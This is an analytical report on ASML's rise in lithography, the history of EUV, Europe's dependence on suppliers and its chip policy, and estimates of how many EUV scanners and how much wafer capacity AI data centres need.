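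GCA had about 90% of the world stepper market around 1980, according to Chuma and Aoshima's *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*. Nikon introduced its first stepper in 1980, after a joint research programme between Japan's government and industry. Its sales grew with those of Japanese chipmakers, which came to hold 90% or more of the market for one generation of memory chips. Nikon led the stepper market in Japan by 1983 and worldwide by 1990.

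ASML kept losing money, and ASM International gave up its half in 1988. Philips kept the company going through another slump in 1991 and 1992 and listed it on the stock exchange in 1995. Chuma and Aoshima give these shares of the world market:

| | ASML | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 14% | 45% | 29% |
| 1997 | 20% | 43% | 25% |
| 1999 | 29% | 35% | 23% |
| 2000 | 30% | 36% | 21% |
| First half of 2002 | 45% | 31% | 20% |

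The figure for 2002 includes Silicon Valley Group (SVG), an American rival that ASML bought in 2001. Including SVG would have raised ASML's share in 2000 from 30% to 37%, so the purchase accounts for about half of the increase.

### Buying in the modules

ASML's machines were largely the work of other companies. Zeiss supplied the lenses, Philips the stages, and Cymer, an American company, most of the lasers. ASML designed the overall system, wrote the software that coordinated it and assembled the machine. Chuma reports in *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry* that Nikon and Canon also bought lasers from Cymer but made their own lenses and stages.

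Chuma and Aoshima, who interviewed engineers and managers at all three companies, dispute the view, held by many in the industry, that this division of labour explained ASML's rise. In their view, ASML, Philips and Zeiss worked together so closely that they resembled a single firm. Philips had its research laboratory a few kilometres from ASML, and Zeiss and ASML exchanged engineers. ASML also gave Zeiss an interest-free loan to be repaid in lenses. ASML could not simply bolt finished modules together, because the whole machine had to be more precise than any of its parts, and engineers had to tune each machine.

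The assembly times in the same study suggest that modules did help somewhat. ASML took 4 to 10 days to assemble a standard machine, 20 to 30 to adjust it, and another 20 to 30 to rebuild it at the customer's fab, for a total of 44 to 70 days. The same steps took Nikon 76 to 120 days. Chuma and Aoshima point out that all three companies took about nine months from order to completion, but a customer waiting to use a new machine would probably have noticed a difference of one or two months.

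They give more weight to how ASML obtained information. Japanese chipmakers kept their processes secret even from their toolmakers. An executive engineer at Canon recalled that until about the mid-1990s, toolmakers knew "almost nothing" about what happened inside the clean room. ASML, by contrast, installed its new machines at imec, the Belgian research centre, where chipmakers and resist makers tested them together. A 1999 project there on 193-nanometre lithography brought in engineers from Intel, Texas Instruments, Micron, Infineon, Tokyo Electron and five resist makers. Nikon and Canon had no comparable meeting place and learned from their customers one at a time.

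Chuma later argued that modules made this cooperation easier. Even an imperfect division into modules gives specialists at different companies a shared picture of the machine, so they can work out where a fault comes from. He calls this benefit "interim modularity". The idea is plausible, and a shared picture would counter the blindness that Henderson and Clark found at GCA, but the benefit is hard to measure.

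Two changes outside ASML also helped. Nikon and Canon had better lenses than ASML until the mid-1990s, when new measuring methods let all three suppliers correct lens errors precisely and the difference almost disappeared. Chipmaking was also shifting away from Japan. TSMC, which had close ties to Philips, was growing quickly, and ASML had about half of the Taiwanese market from the mid-1990s.

Chuma tested whether Nikon's decline simply followed that of its Japanese customers. In annual data from 1986 to 2003, Nikon's market share rose and fell with Japan's share of world chip sales. But Nikon also lost share as the world chip market grew and after deep ultraviolet machines became the main type sold, while ASML gained share in both cases. This is only modest evidence that Nikon had problems of its own, because the data cover at most 18 years and the variable for deep ultraviolet also captures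 everything else that changed around 1998.

### Water instead of a new laser

By 2004, the best 193-nanometre scanners from ASML and Nikon had numerical apertures of 0.93 and 0.92, already close to the limit for a dry machine. The industry had planned to move to 157-nanometre lasers, but Chuma and Aoshima reported that resist makers had no material suitable for volume production at that wavelength.

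The alternative was to keep the 193-nanometre laser and put water between the lens and the wafer. Burn-Jeng Lin, a lithography specialist at TSMC, championed this idea in 2002, and ASML had a prototype the following year. The theoretical limit for an immersion scanner is a half-pitch of about 36 nanometres. For a dry 157-nanometre scanner, the same formula gives

0.25 × 157 / 0.93 = 42 nanometres.

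Immersion was therefore better even in theory, and chipmakers could still use most of what they knew about masks and resists for 193-nanometre light. Adner and Kapoor's reasoning implies that this favours an early entrant, but their data end too early to test it on immersion.

Nikon also built immersion scanners, so immersion alone doesn't explain ASML's lead. ASML's Twinscan machines, introduced around 2000, have two wafer stages and could measure one wafer dry while exposing another under water, which probably made the switch to immersion easier. Nikon sued, claiming that Twinscan used its inventions, and in 2004 ASML and Zeiss agreed to pay it about $145 million to settle. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts ASML's share of immersion machines at 98.7%.

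### Who could join EUV LLC

Research on EUV began well before ASML took part. In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented an image made with EUV light, then called soft X-rays. His audience "seemed unwilling to believe" him, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). Researchers at Bell Laboratories and the US national laboratories took up similar work. When the US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the mid-1990s, Intel provided temporary funding to keep the researchers together.

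In 1997, Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a company called EUV LLC to continue the work. It agreed to pay $250 million over three years for research at the Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia laboratories. In return, its members received the rights to the resulting inventions. New American members could join for at least $5 million, as Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported. The programme was planned for three years but lasted six, according to Gwyn and Wurm's *EUV LLC* (2008).

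The choice of who would build the machines was political. The Commerce Department described the next generation of lithography as a chance for the United States to "regain leadership in international markets", which Nikon and Canon then dominated. The government refused to let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese toolmakers. A former head of the consortium later wrote that this had "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment" for EUV.

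Intel wanted ASML to join the consortium, which admitted it in 1999 despite objections from some American officials. According to VerWey, ASML promised in return a factory in the United States comparable to the one in the Netherlands, 55% American components in its future EUV machines, and access to the results of its European research programme. Infineon, a German chipmaker, later negotiated access for $10 million. Micron and IBM also joined.

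Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) noted that ASML was also developing a rival to EUV that used electron beams. An American industry task force had ranked EUV fourth in 1997, behind methods based on X-rays, electrons and ions. ASML gave up electron beams in early 2001, partly because they exposed too few wafers an hour. Nikon kept working on its own electron-beam machine until 2005, alongside EUV.

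Also in 2001, after a long national security review, the US government allowed ASML to buy SVG in a share deal worth about $1.6 billion when announced. SVG, which had taken over Perkin-Elmer's lithography business, was Intel's traditional supplier, so the purchase gave ASML a way into Intel. It also meant that the United States lost its last maker of leading-edge lithography machines. VerWey writes that the government forced ASML to sell Tinsley, SVG's optics business, but this is doubtful because Chuma later listed the former Tinsley, under the name ASML Optics, as the polisher of ASML's lenses.

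### Fifteen years late

EUV LLC aimed to have a machine ready for a fab in 2004. The first products containing chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019.

The consortium produced a working prototype, but the light source was too weak and didn't last, masks had defects, and resists were not good enough. Chipmakers could also wait for EUV because immersion and multi-patterning kept improving their chips. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) described the "unexpectedly long old age" of optical lithography years before immersion extended it again. In 2005, a keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever "print a wafer for profit with EUV".

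ASML shipped its first two EUV prototypes in 2006, to imec and to a research centre in New York State. Nikon reported in 2007 that it would ship its first two EUV machines, to Intel and a Japanese consortium. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, because of the cost. In 2001, the two remaining contenders had quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine, but the one Samsung received from ASML in 2010 cost $120 million.

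In 2012, ASML asked its largest customers to invest. According to VerWey, Intel committed $4 billion, and TSMC and Samsung committed $1 billion each. Most of this money bought ASML shares, and ASML passed the proceeds on to its existing shareholders. The three companies contributed about €1.4 billion directly to research over five years. Also in 2012, ASML agreed to buy Cymer, which was developing the EUV light source, for $2.5 billion. Even with Cymer in-house and a laser from Trumpf, ASML did not demonstrate the 250 watts of light-source power required for mass production until 2017.

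### Three explanations for ASML's lead

**Better organisation** as an explanation fits the years from 1995 to 2002 best. ASML learned from more customers than its rivals did, and it gained market share before EUV mattered. But ASML was already buying lenses from Zeiss when its share was below 10%. GCA and Hitachi also bought lenses from Zeiss, and both left the market. Chuma gives their dependence on outside lenses as one of the reasons. Buying modules from suppliers may therefore have become an advantage only once Zeiss's lenses had caught up with those of Nikon and Canon.

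Organisation also doesn't explain why ASML kept its lead in the move to EUV when earlier leaders had lost theirs. EUV changed the light source, the optics and the mask all at once. Henderson and Clark would call this a radical innovation, and they expected such innovations to hurt established firms as well. Perhaps a company whose main skill is integrating other firms' parts loses less when those parts change, but one case is not enough to establish this.

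American research and politics only partly explain ASML's lead. They gave ASML access to the national laboratories and kept its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, out of the EUV LLC consortium. The US government also let ASML buy the American company SVG. However, ASML's market share doubled between 1995 and 1999, mostly before it joined the consortium, and it overtook Nikon with deep ultraviolet machines. Nikon and Canon also had a government-backed EUV programme in Japan, researchers from all sides met at annual workshops from 1999, and Nikon built EUV machines. American policy also does not explain why no American company won, since SVG had worked on EUV optics in the 1990s and was closer to Intel than ASML was.

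The argument that ASML won because **customers shared the risk** rests largely on their 2012 investment, but Nikon had already dropped out by then. The money may have helped ASML finish EUV sooner, but it can't be why ASML beat Nikon. Before that, customers had backed both sides. In 2003, Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep it committed to EUV, and put $20 million into Cymer. Customers did give ASML a place to improve its machines. AI Futures Project quotes the TSMC director in charge of EUV as saying that TSMC and ASML worked as "one team". But chipmakers are likely to work most closely with the toolmaker that already looks strongest, so this cooperation was probably a result of ASML's lead as well as a cause.

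The repeated delays to EUV after 2004 may have favoured ASML, which was the largest toolmaker and could fund the research from its growing immersion business, while Nikon and Canon had to fund the same research as their market shares shrank. If so, much depended on ASML's success in immersion, which all three explanations are weakest at explaining. The American laboratories had little to do with immersion, chipmakers could buy from either ASML or Nikon, and Nikon had plenty of good optics and patents. ASML's two-stage design at best partly explains why Nikon, which also made immersion machines, ended up with almost none of the market.

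## What Europe controls in lithography and what it lacks

ASML relied on others to build its lead, and it still relies on them to build its machines. It estimates that other companies supply about 80% of the bill of materials. The hardest parts to make come mostly from Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and most of the finished scanners go to Asia. Europe's power over the technology depends on both these suppliers and the buyers in Asia.

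### The makers of the parts

ASML has 5,100 suppliers, as AI Futures Project says, but only about 900 of them supply parts and modules for its products (ASML, 2025). The other 4,200 or so sell it everything else that a company with more than 44,000 employees needs.

A handful of sites make the most important parts of an EUV scanner:

| Part | Maker | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors, illuminator, collector | Carl Zeiss SMT | Germany |
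| Carbon dioxide laser | Trumpf | Germany |
| Tin-droplet generator and other source parts | ASML, formerly Cymer | San Diego, United States |
| Modules that hold and move the mask | ASML, formerly SVG | Wilton, United States |
| Wafer clamps | ASML, formerly Berliner Glas | Berlin, Germany |
| Wafer handler and other mechanical modules | VDL | Netherlands |
| Final assembly | ASML | Veldhoven, Netherlands |

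ASML bought 24.9% of Zeiss SMT for €1 billion in a deal announced in 2016. The Zeiss group, which belongs to a foundation, owns the rest. ASML's stake is just below the level at which German company law usually lets a minority owner block major decisions. ASML probably gets more influence from the two companies' exclusive supply arrangement and from its loans to Zeiss. The loans, which pay for new capacity at Zeiss, reached €1.9 billion at the end of 2025, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier, according to longform.social. ASML had also financed Zeiss earlier, with a loan that Zeiss repaid in lenses.

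Trumpf, a family-owned maker of machine tools and lasers near Stuttgart, is ASML's only supplier of a laser that amplifies short infrared pulses to an average power of tens of kilowatts. VDL, a family-owned Dutch group, took over the former machine works of Philips, which helped to create ASML, in 2006. The works still supplies ASML.

ASML owns the sites in San Diego and Wilton, but they are subject to American law. This gives the US government some control over every EUV scanner, wherever ASML assembles it.

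Toolmakers and chipmakers test new machines together at Imec, which signed a five-year partnership with ASML in March 2025 but makes no part of the scanner. Imec is a European strength, but Europe would find it difficult to withhold access from others because Imec's work depends on foreign chipmakers taking part.

### Parts with a single source

ASML calls its usual policy "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means that it buys a part from one company while making sure that a second has the skills to make it. For many EUV parts, ASML says a second source is often economically impractical because the parts are so complex and specialised. DUV scanners are less exposed in one respect, since ASML can get their lasers from San Diego or from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company.

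This dependence had a mild test in January 2022, when a fire damaged part of the Berlin factory where ASML makes wafer clamps for EUV scanners. ASML found workarounds and avoided a significant loss of output that year. The fire destroyed floor space and equipment, but ASML still had the people who knew how to make the clamps.

Nobody has yet had to replace Zeiss or Trumpf in EUV, so the best guide to how long that would take is how long the original work took. Raising the light source from one watt to production power took seven years, and Cymer was already an experienced maker of lithography lasers when the work began. ASML needed "almost 10 years" to get its first EXE:5200B High-NA scanner working to full specification, with all its main suppliers in place.

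A new maker of EUV mirrors would lack Zeiss's experience and its polishing and measuring equipment, so ten years is a reasonable guess for the optics, though it could take longer. The laser might take less time, because Mitsubishi Electric has also built powerful carbon dioxide lasers for an experimental EUV source. Other precision engineers could probably learn to make VDL's modules within a few years if ASML gave them the drawings.

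These estimates apply to a replacement that ASML wants and helps to develop. A country trying to build the whole machine without ASML's help would face all the delays at once.

### What Europe lacks after the scanner

Customers in China, Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 79.6% of ASML's sales in 2025, and the rest went to the United States, Japan, Europe and other markets. Europe buys most of its advanced chips from abroad, even though it sells the machines used to make them.

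The European Union makes less than 10% of the world's chips, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). Its manufacturers are strong in power electronics, microcontrollers and sensors, which cars and factories need in large numbers. The best known are Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics. Neither they nor any European-owned foundry makes leading-edge processors.

Foreign companies have only partly filled this gap. Intel uses EUV at its fab in Ireland, but in 2025 it cancelled a much larger project in Magdeburg, Germany. TSMC is building a fab in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP as minority partners, but it will make chips at 28 to 12 nanometres, which do not require EUV.

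Europe is also weak in accelerator design. Japan's SoftBank bought Graphcore, once the leading British designer of AI chips, in 2024. Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026) reports the EU's latest attempt to help start-ups in this field. ASML spent nine times that amount on research and development in 2025.

Europe also has little computing power. In Epoch AI's 2025 sample of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for Europe and the rest of the world. The sample covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is too large for that to change the ranking.

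In 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, for a stake of about 11%. The deal gives Mistral money and an important customer, but Mistral still has to get its accelerators from the same foreign suppliers as everyone else.

### The 20% target

The EU adopted its first Chips Act in September 2023. The Council of the EU gives the Act's 2030 target as "at least 20% of world production in value" of "cutting-edge and sustainable semiconductors". This wording does not make clear which chips count, but officials and auditors have compared the target with Europe's share of the whole market.

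The European Court of Auditors' *Key facts and findings* (2025) judged the Act "highly unlikely" to reach this "overly ambitious" target and called for a "reality check". The auditors accepted that the Act had given the industry new impetus. But the European Commission had a limited mandate and resources, so the result depended largely on national governments and private investors. Belga News Agency's *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors* puts the planned investment at about €86 billion.

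The Commission's own forecast supports the auditors. In July 2024, the Commission expected Europe's share to rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030, EUbusiness reports. Even that forecast now looks high, because Intel still planned to build in Magdeburg at the time. The auditors had warned that because a few large projects received much of the funding, the failure of one could affect the whole sector.

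The AI boom has moved the target further away. World chip sales were $796 billion in 2025, and European Parliament Research cites an industry forecast of $1.91 trillion for 2027. If Europe had 10% of the market in 2025 and wanted 20% in 2027, the value of its output would have to grow by a factor of

(0.20 × 1,910) / (0.10 × 796) = 4.8.

Fabs cannot expand nearly that fast, so much of the growth in the world market must come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive chips, especially accelerators and memory. Europe's share by value can therefore fall while its fabs produce more.

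The same briefing forecasts that AI-related chips will make up more than 70% of the market by 2030. If Europe made none of them, it would need two-thirds of all other chip sales to reach 20% overall. The share it actually needs is somewhat lower because European companies sell power chips for AI data centres, but no plausible expansion in car and industrial chips would be enough.

The target is also a poor measure of Europe's importance to the industry because it counts chips, so ASML's scanners don't directly contribute to it. Europe can hold a monopoly on EUV with 10% of the chip market, and reaching 20% would not necessarily give it a leading-edge fab.

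### The second Chips Act

The European Commission proposed a replacement for the first Chips Act in June 2026. The *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the EU still depends on other countries for advanced manufacturing and chip design. According to European Parliament Research, the first Act concentrated too much on very large fabs and too little on design, packaging, materials and demand from European industry.

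AENEAS's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) credits the first Chips Act with helping to mobilise more than €52 billion of public and private investment. Under the Act, the EU also set up five pilot lines, where companies can try out new processes before building a fab. The European Commission has approved state aid for chip facilities involving more than €33 billion of investment, according to its *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*, but approval does not guarantee that companies will finish them.

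The draft EU Chips Act 2.0 would let governments subsidise a wider range of "first-of-a-kind" projects. Bits&Chips' *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (2026) lists manufacturing equipment and specialty materials among them. Europe could then fund suppliers like ASML's, where it already has an advantage. The change would do less to give Europe an advanced foundry, which needs enormous investment and customers willing to leave TSMC.

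In early December 2026, the proposal still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. When it was launched, Science|Business reported that the Commission had given no indication of the funding. The funding depends partly on negotiations over the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. In November, the industry association ESIA asked in its *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026) for a protected share of that budget for chips.

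### Keeping ASML in the Netherlands

Europe could also lose part of its lithography industry. In early 2024, ASML complained about Dutch plans to restrict immigration and about crowded infrastructure around its headquarters, and raised the possibility of expanding abroad. The Dutch government responded in March with Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion package for housing, transport, the electricity grid and technical education in the Eindhoven region.

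Immigration matters to ASML because 28% of its employees worldwide are not citizens of the country they work in. Housing matters too, and the company has invested in local housing projects. It now plans to expand at a site in Eindhoven. ASML held its annual press conference there in January 2026, when there was "nothing there to see yet".

It is hard to know how much the package influenced this decision. ASML could credibly threaten to build its next factory elsewhere, but a threat to move the existing one was never very credible because the move would have separated the company from its Dutch suppliers and thousands of experienced engineers. ASML also intends to find more suppliers in Asia and to strengthen its manufacturing in Europe, Asia and the United States. Europe could therefore make a smaller share of each machine even if the headquarters never moves.

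A foreign takeover of ASML is less likely. *Europe's most valuable company says it cannot build chip kit fast enough* (Ingham, 2026) puts its market value at nearly €600 billion, which few buyers could afford. A Dutch foundation could also resist a hostile bid by exercising its option on preference shares, and the Dutch government can review purchases of companies with sensitive technology.

### How much leverage the monopoly gives

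The argument for European leverage is that TSMC, Samsung and Intel cannot make their most advanced chips without EUV scanners. Only one company sells these scanners, and a replacement would take many years. The Dutch government decides on that company's export licences and could, in principle, demand something in return for them, such as a guaranteed supply of accelerators or a leading-edge fab in Europe.

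Machines already in fabs would keep running if Europe refused to deliver new scanners, so refusing to service them would have a much faster effect. For example, tin gradually contaminates the collector mirror in an EUV source, and fabs need replacements from Zeiss. Service and upgrades made up a quarter of ASML's sales in 2025. ASML warns that customers may do more of this work themselves or hire other firms, but that is harder for EUV than for older machines.

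The first difficulty is ASML's dependence on **American parts**. Some of ASML's exports need an American licence as well as a Dutch one, so either government can block them. The United States has already used this power in its dispute with the Netherlands over sales to China. If Europe threatened American chipmakers, the United States could hold back light-source parts made in San Diego, and ASML would soon be unable to complete EUV scanners. Europe can therefore refuse a sale most safely when the United States agrees.

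ASML's dependence on Asian customers is a smaller weakness than it first appears. Taiwan and South Korea bought half of what ASML sold in 2025, or about €16.5 billion. At ASML's average gross margin of 51.8%, losing all those sales would have cut gross profit by about €8.5 billion and reduced operating income from €12.1 billion to about €3.5 billion. That would be painful, but ASML could survive it for a year or two. Chipmakers would have more trouble managing without ASML's machines.

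The greater harm to Europe from a boycott of Taiwan or South Korea would be the loss of chips for its own data centres. Nvidia's accelerators depend on TSMC and on Korean memory, and European companies have no domestic alternative. Europe's weakness in manufacturing therefore reduces the value of its lithography monopoly.

**Chinese materials** are a third constraint. ASML's machines and those of its suppliers contain rare earth elements, and China has imposed export controls on certain minerals. ASML believes the risk of restrictions or shortages is growing.

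A dispute in 2025 showed how quickly China can respond. The Dutch government issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of chips that Nexperia packages in China, and within weeks European carmakers were warning of production stoppages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. ASML's monopoly did not deter China from withholding the chips, which were among the simplest on the market. The Netherlands had already barred China from buying EUV scanners, so it had less left to threaten to withhold.

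Authority over these exports is also divided within Europe. The Netherlands grants ASML's export licences, Germany has authority over exports by Zeiss and Trumpf, and the Commission can propose common rules but does not issue the licences. A coordinated threat would require at least the Dutch and German governments to accept the consequences. Germany would have particular reason to hesitate because its car industry depends on Chinese chips and materials.

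So far, Europe has not turned its position in lithography into advanced fabs. Germany agreed to pay up to €5 billion, about half the cost, towards a TSMC fab in Dresden that will make chips well behind the leading edge. The payment suggests that European governments either could not use lithography as a bargaining tool or did not try. It doesn't prove that Europe has no bargaining power, because the United States and Japan have also subsidised TSMC.

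The monopoly is more useful for defence. The United States cannot restrict EUV sales effectively without Dutch cooperation, which gives the Netherlands a say in decisions it would otherwise have to accept. A country that threatened to cut off Europe's supply of advanced chips would have to consider the risk to its own scanners. As long as ASML cannot meet all its orders, even changing who receives machines first could matter, but at present ASML and its customers decide that, and governments are involved mainly through export licences.

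## How many machines are built and how long buyers wait

ASML expects to ship about 65 low-NA EUV scanners and 130 immersion DUV scanners in 2026. It plans to raise capacity for both by 30% in 2027. In July it announced that it was investigating another 30% increase for 2028 (ASML, 2026). By October it was considering perhaps a dozen EUV scanners on top of that, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*.

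| Machines per year | 2026 | 2027 (planned) | 2028 (under study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV | 65 | 85 | 110, perhaps 120 |
| Immersion DUV | 130 | 170 | 220 |

High-NA scanners are extra but still few. ASML sold one in the second quarter of 2026.

The wafer capacity added by new EUV machines will grow faster than the number of machines. Some of those shipped in 2026 are the older NXE:3600D, but the Zeiss optics for that model run out this year. From 2027 nearly all will be the faster NXE:3800E or its successor. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in July that 30% more machines would therefore mean about 45% more added wafer capacity, according to the transcript in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

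ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The company expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the whole year, over a third more than in 2025.

### A promise in April, an admission in October

In April 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". In July he said that capacity was sufficient to meet demand, but that demand kept changing. In October he acknowledged that ASML would fall short in 2027 and 2028.

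ASML had expanded a good deal in between. Earlier in the year Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that ASML would make about 80 EUV machines in 2027 and only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. ASML's plan for 2028 is already higher than his figure for 2030. Fouquet could not keep his promise because customers raised their forecasts faster than ASML raised its plans.

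Customers' forecasts may be too high, because in a shortage a buyer that expects to receive only part of its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that ASML's estimate of the shortfall depends on these forecasts, which can change before delivery. Nobody outside ASML and its customers knows how large the shortfall is.

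It is also unclear what limits production. Patel blames the suppliers, including Zeiss, for not preparing for demand on this scale. Each company in the chain trims the forecast it receives from its customer, so the companies furthest from the data centres expand least. Fouquet said in October that the supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor. If so, the limit would be ASML's own factory, but he said in July that both 30% increases would fit into existing clean rooms.

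If ASML has a fixed number of assembly bays, its yearly output is the number of bays divided by the time each machine spends in one. To go from 65 machines to 110 in the same bays, ASML would have to cut that time by 41%. It could also rearrange the floor to fit in more bays or move some of the work elsewhere. ASML does plan to shorten assembly times, but each further cut is likely to be harder than the last. The first phase of the new site in Eindhoven should ease the shortage of space, but it won't open until 2029.

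### From down payment to working chips

Customers now make a large down payment when they order a machine. Dassen described the amount as "enough to hurt" if they later cancel. They then wait for a production slot.

ASML has to order parts well before it assembles a machine. In 2025 it told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion scanners than customers ended up wanting. Output of these machines was therefore low in the first half of 2026, as Dassen explained in the longer transcript in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), and ASML expected to catch up in the second half. The wrong forecast for the optics delayed output by at least half a year, even though the product was mature and the supplier experienced.

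Assembling a machine takes months. The scanners that Chuma and Aoshima studied two decades ago took about nine months from order to completion. According to Dolphin Research, a questioner on ASML's October 2025 earnings call said DUV machines take three to six months to deliver. For EUV machines in late 2026, the queue affects the wait more than assembly time does. By July 2026, customers had ordered nearly all the EUV machines planned for 2027, so new orders will usually be delivered in 2028.

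ASML takes each finished EUV scanner apart, flies it to the customer in many planes, puts it back together and tests it again. Patel says this takes "many, many months". The chipmaker then has to qualify the machine, which means printing test wafers and checking that the new scanner's layers line up with those from its other scanners.

After that, the machine can start on products. ASML says a wafer takes up to six months to become finished chips. The chips must then be packaged with their memory and installed in servers. Shortages of memory or packaging can add further delays.

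The table adds up these steps for an EUV scanner ordered in October 2026 for delivery in 2028.

| Step | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a slot, including parts and assembly | 15–26 | Delivery between January and December 2028 |
| Shipping, installation and qualification | 3–9 | Assumption, based on Patel's "many, many months" |
| Processing the first wafers | 3–6 | ASML gives six as the maximum |
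| Packaging, testing and installing the servers | 1–3 | Assumption |
| **Total** | **22–44** | |

The first accelerators would start work between August 2028 and June 2030. The data centre doesn't delay them, because builders can put one up in less than a year while the chipmaker waits. Amazon has done it in eight months, according to Patel.

Needing a new fab lengthens the wait, because a fab takes two to three years to build and the scanner can't be installed without one. A buyer that starts building the fab and orders the scanner on the same day would need 31 to 54 months. The length of that wait depends more on the fab's construction than on ASML's queue.

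### How many wafers one machine can print

The number of wafers that one EUV scanner can supply in a year is

wafers per year = throughput × 8,760 × availability / EUV layers,

where throughput is in wafers an hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the division is necessary because each wafer returns to a scanner for every EUV layer. With round numbers of 200 wafers an hour, 80% availability and 20 layers, the answer is

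200 × 8,760 × 0.8 / 20 = 70,080.

According to Patel, a 3 nm wafer has about 70 printed layers, 20 of which use EUV, and an EUV machine is available about 90% of the time. ASML rates the NXE:3800E at 220 wafers an hour. At that rate and availability, one machine could print the EUV layers of about 86,700 such wafers a year.

However, Patel uses only 75 wafers an hour, which gives 29,600. He doesn't explain the figure, but the true average for machines now in fabs is probably closer to his, because many are older and slower. Fabs may also use a higher dose than the one behind ASML's rating, and test wafers and waiting also take up machine time. A new NXE:3800E should do considerably better.

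Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* makes the opposite choice, multiplying roughly 280 machines by 230 wafers an hour and arriving at 30 million wafers a year for the whole industry, or 107,000 per machine. At Patel's speed, the same machines would supply about 8 million. Estimates of the world's EUV capacity therefore depend far more on the assumed throughput than on the number of machines.

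If each wafer yields 48 good large dies and each accelerator contains two, one scanner could supply the processors for about 710,000 accelerators a year at Patel's speed, or 2.1 million at the rated speed. The real number is lower because making the accelerators' memory and the other advanced chips in their servers also takes EUV time.

### How many machines a gigawatt needs

AI companies measure their data centres by electrical power, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Patel estimates that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin accelerators takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm, and 170,000 wafers of memory. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million exposures. The memory and 5 nm wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

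At 75 wafers an hour and 90% availability, one machine makes 591,000 exposures a year. A gigawatt needs 2,000,000 exposures, or 2,000,000 / 591,000 = 3.4 machines working for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5. The same machines can supply another gigawatt the following year.

The figure of 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt looks high. An accelerator with two large dies draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the processors, networking and cooling, so a gigawatt can power about 500,000 accelerators. These contain a million dies, which require about 21,000 wafers if each wafer yields 48 good dies. Central processors and network chips add to this, but probably not enough to reach 55,000. If the right number were 30,000 wafers, the total would fall to 1.5 million exposures, which would require 2.5 machines.

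Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026) calculates that 20 extra machines a year would yield 3 to 5 million more dies of the kind used in GPUs. At a million dies per gigawatt, this gives an alternative estimate of four to seven machines per gigawatt.

| Basis | EUV machines per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Patel's wafers at ASML's rated speed | 1.2 |
| 30,000 wafers at 3 nm, Patel's speed | 2.5 |
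| Patel | 3.5 |
| Live in the Future's dies | 4–7 |

The last row measures something slightly different, because Live in the Future spreads the machines over all of ASML's customers, many of whom make other chips. Patel's estimate is the most useful of the four because he gives his inputs, but it is probably too high for new machines, because he seems to assume too many wafers and a new NXE:3800E should print more than 75 an hour. For the mix of machines now in fabs, an estimate of two to four per gigawatt would be reasonable.

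Even at 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 85 EUV machines planned for 2027 could produce about 24 gigawatts of accelerators a year if they made nothing else. Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV machines in fabs at the beginning of 2026. ASML's plans would raise that to between 510 and 570 by the end of 2028, enough for roughly 145 to 165 gigawatts a year.

This is far more than any one company has asked for, but four companies together would need more than 250 gigawatts a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030, Elon Musk wants 100, and Patel expects Google and Anthropic each to need about as much as OpenAI. Phones and personal computers need EUV chips too. Until recently, chipmakers could make more AI chips by making fewer for phones and computers. Patel argues that little room is left to do this because Nvidia is already TSMC's biggest customer.

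### Upgrading the machines already in fabs

A chipmaker that already owns scanners can get more wafers by upgrading them instead of waiting until 2028 for new ones. ASML sells upgrades for every version of its low-NA EUV and immersion machines. Upgrades don't need a production slot, extra clean-room space or transport by several cargo planes. Many are now mainly software, so the machine is out of use only briefly, though ASML doesn't say for how long.

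Modest speed gains per machine add up because many machines are in use. The NXE:3800E became 13% faster in about a year, and in July Dassen also mentioned a "230" configuration, presumably for 230 wafers an hour. If upgrades made the 250 to 300 EUV machines in fabs 10% faster on average, that would be equivalent to adding 25 to 30 machines of the same kind, compared with ASML's planned increase of 20 machines for 2027.

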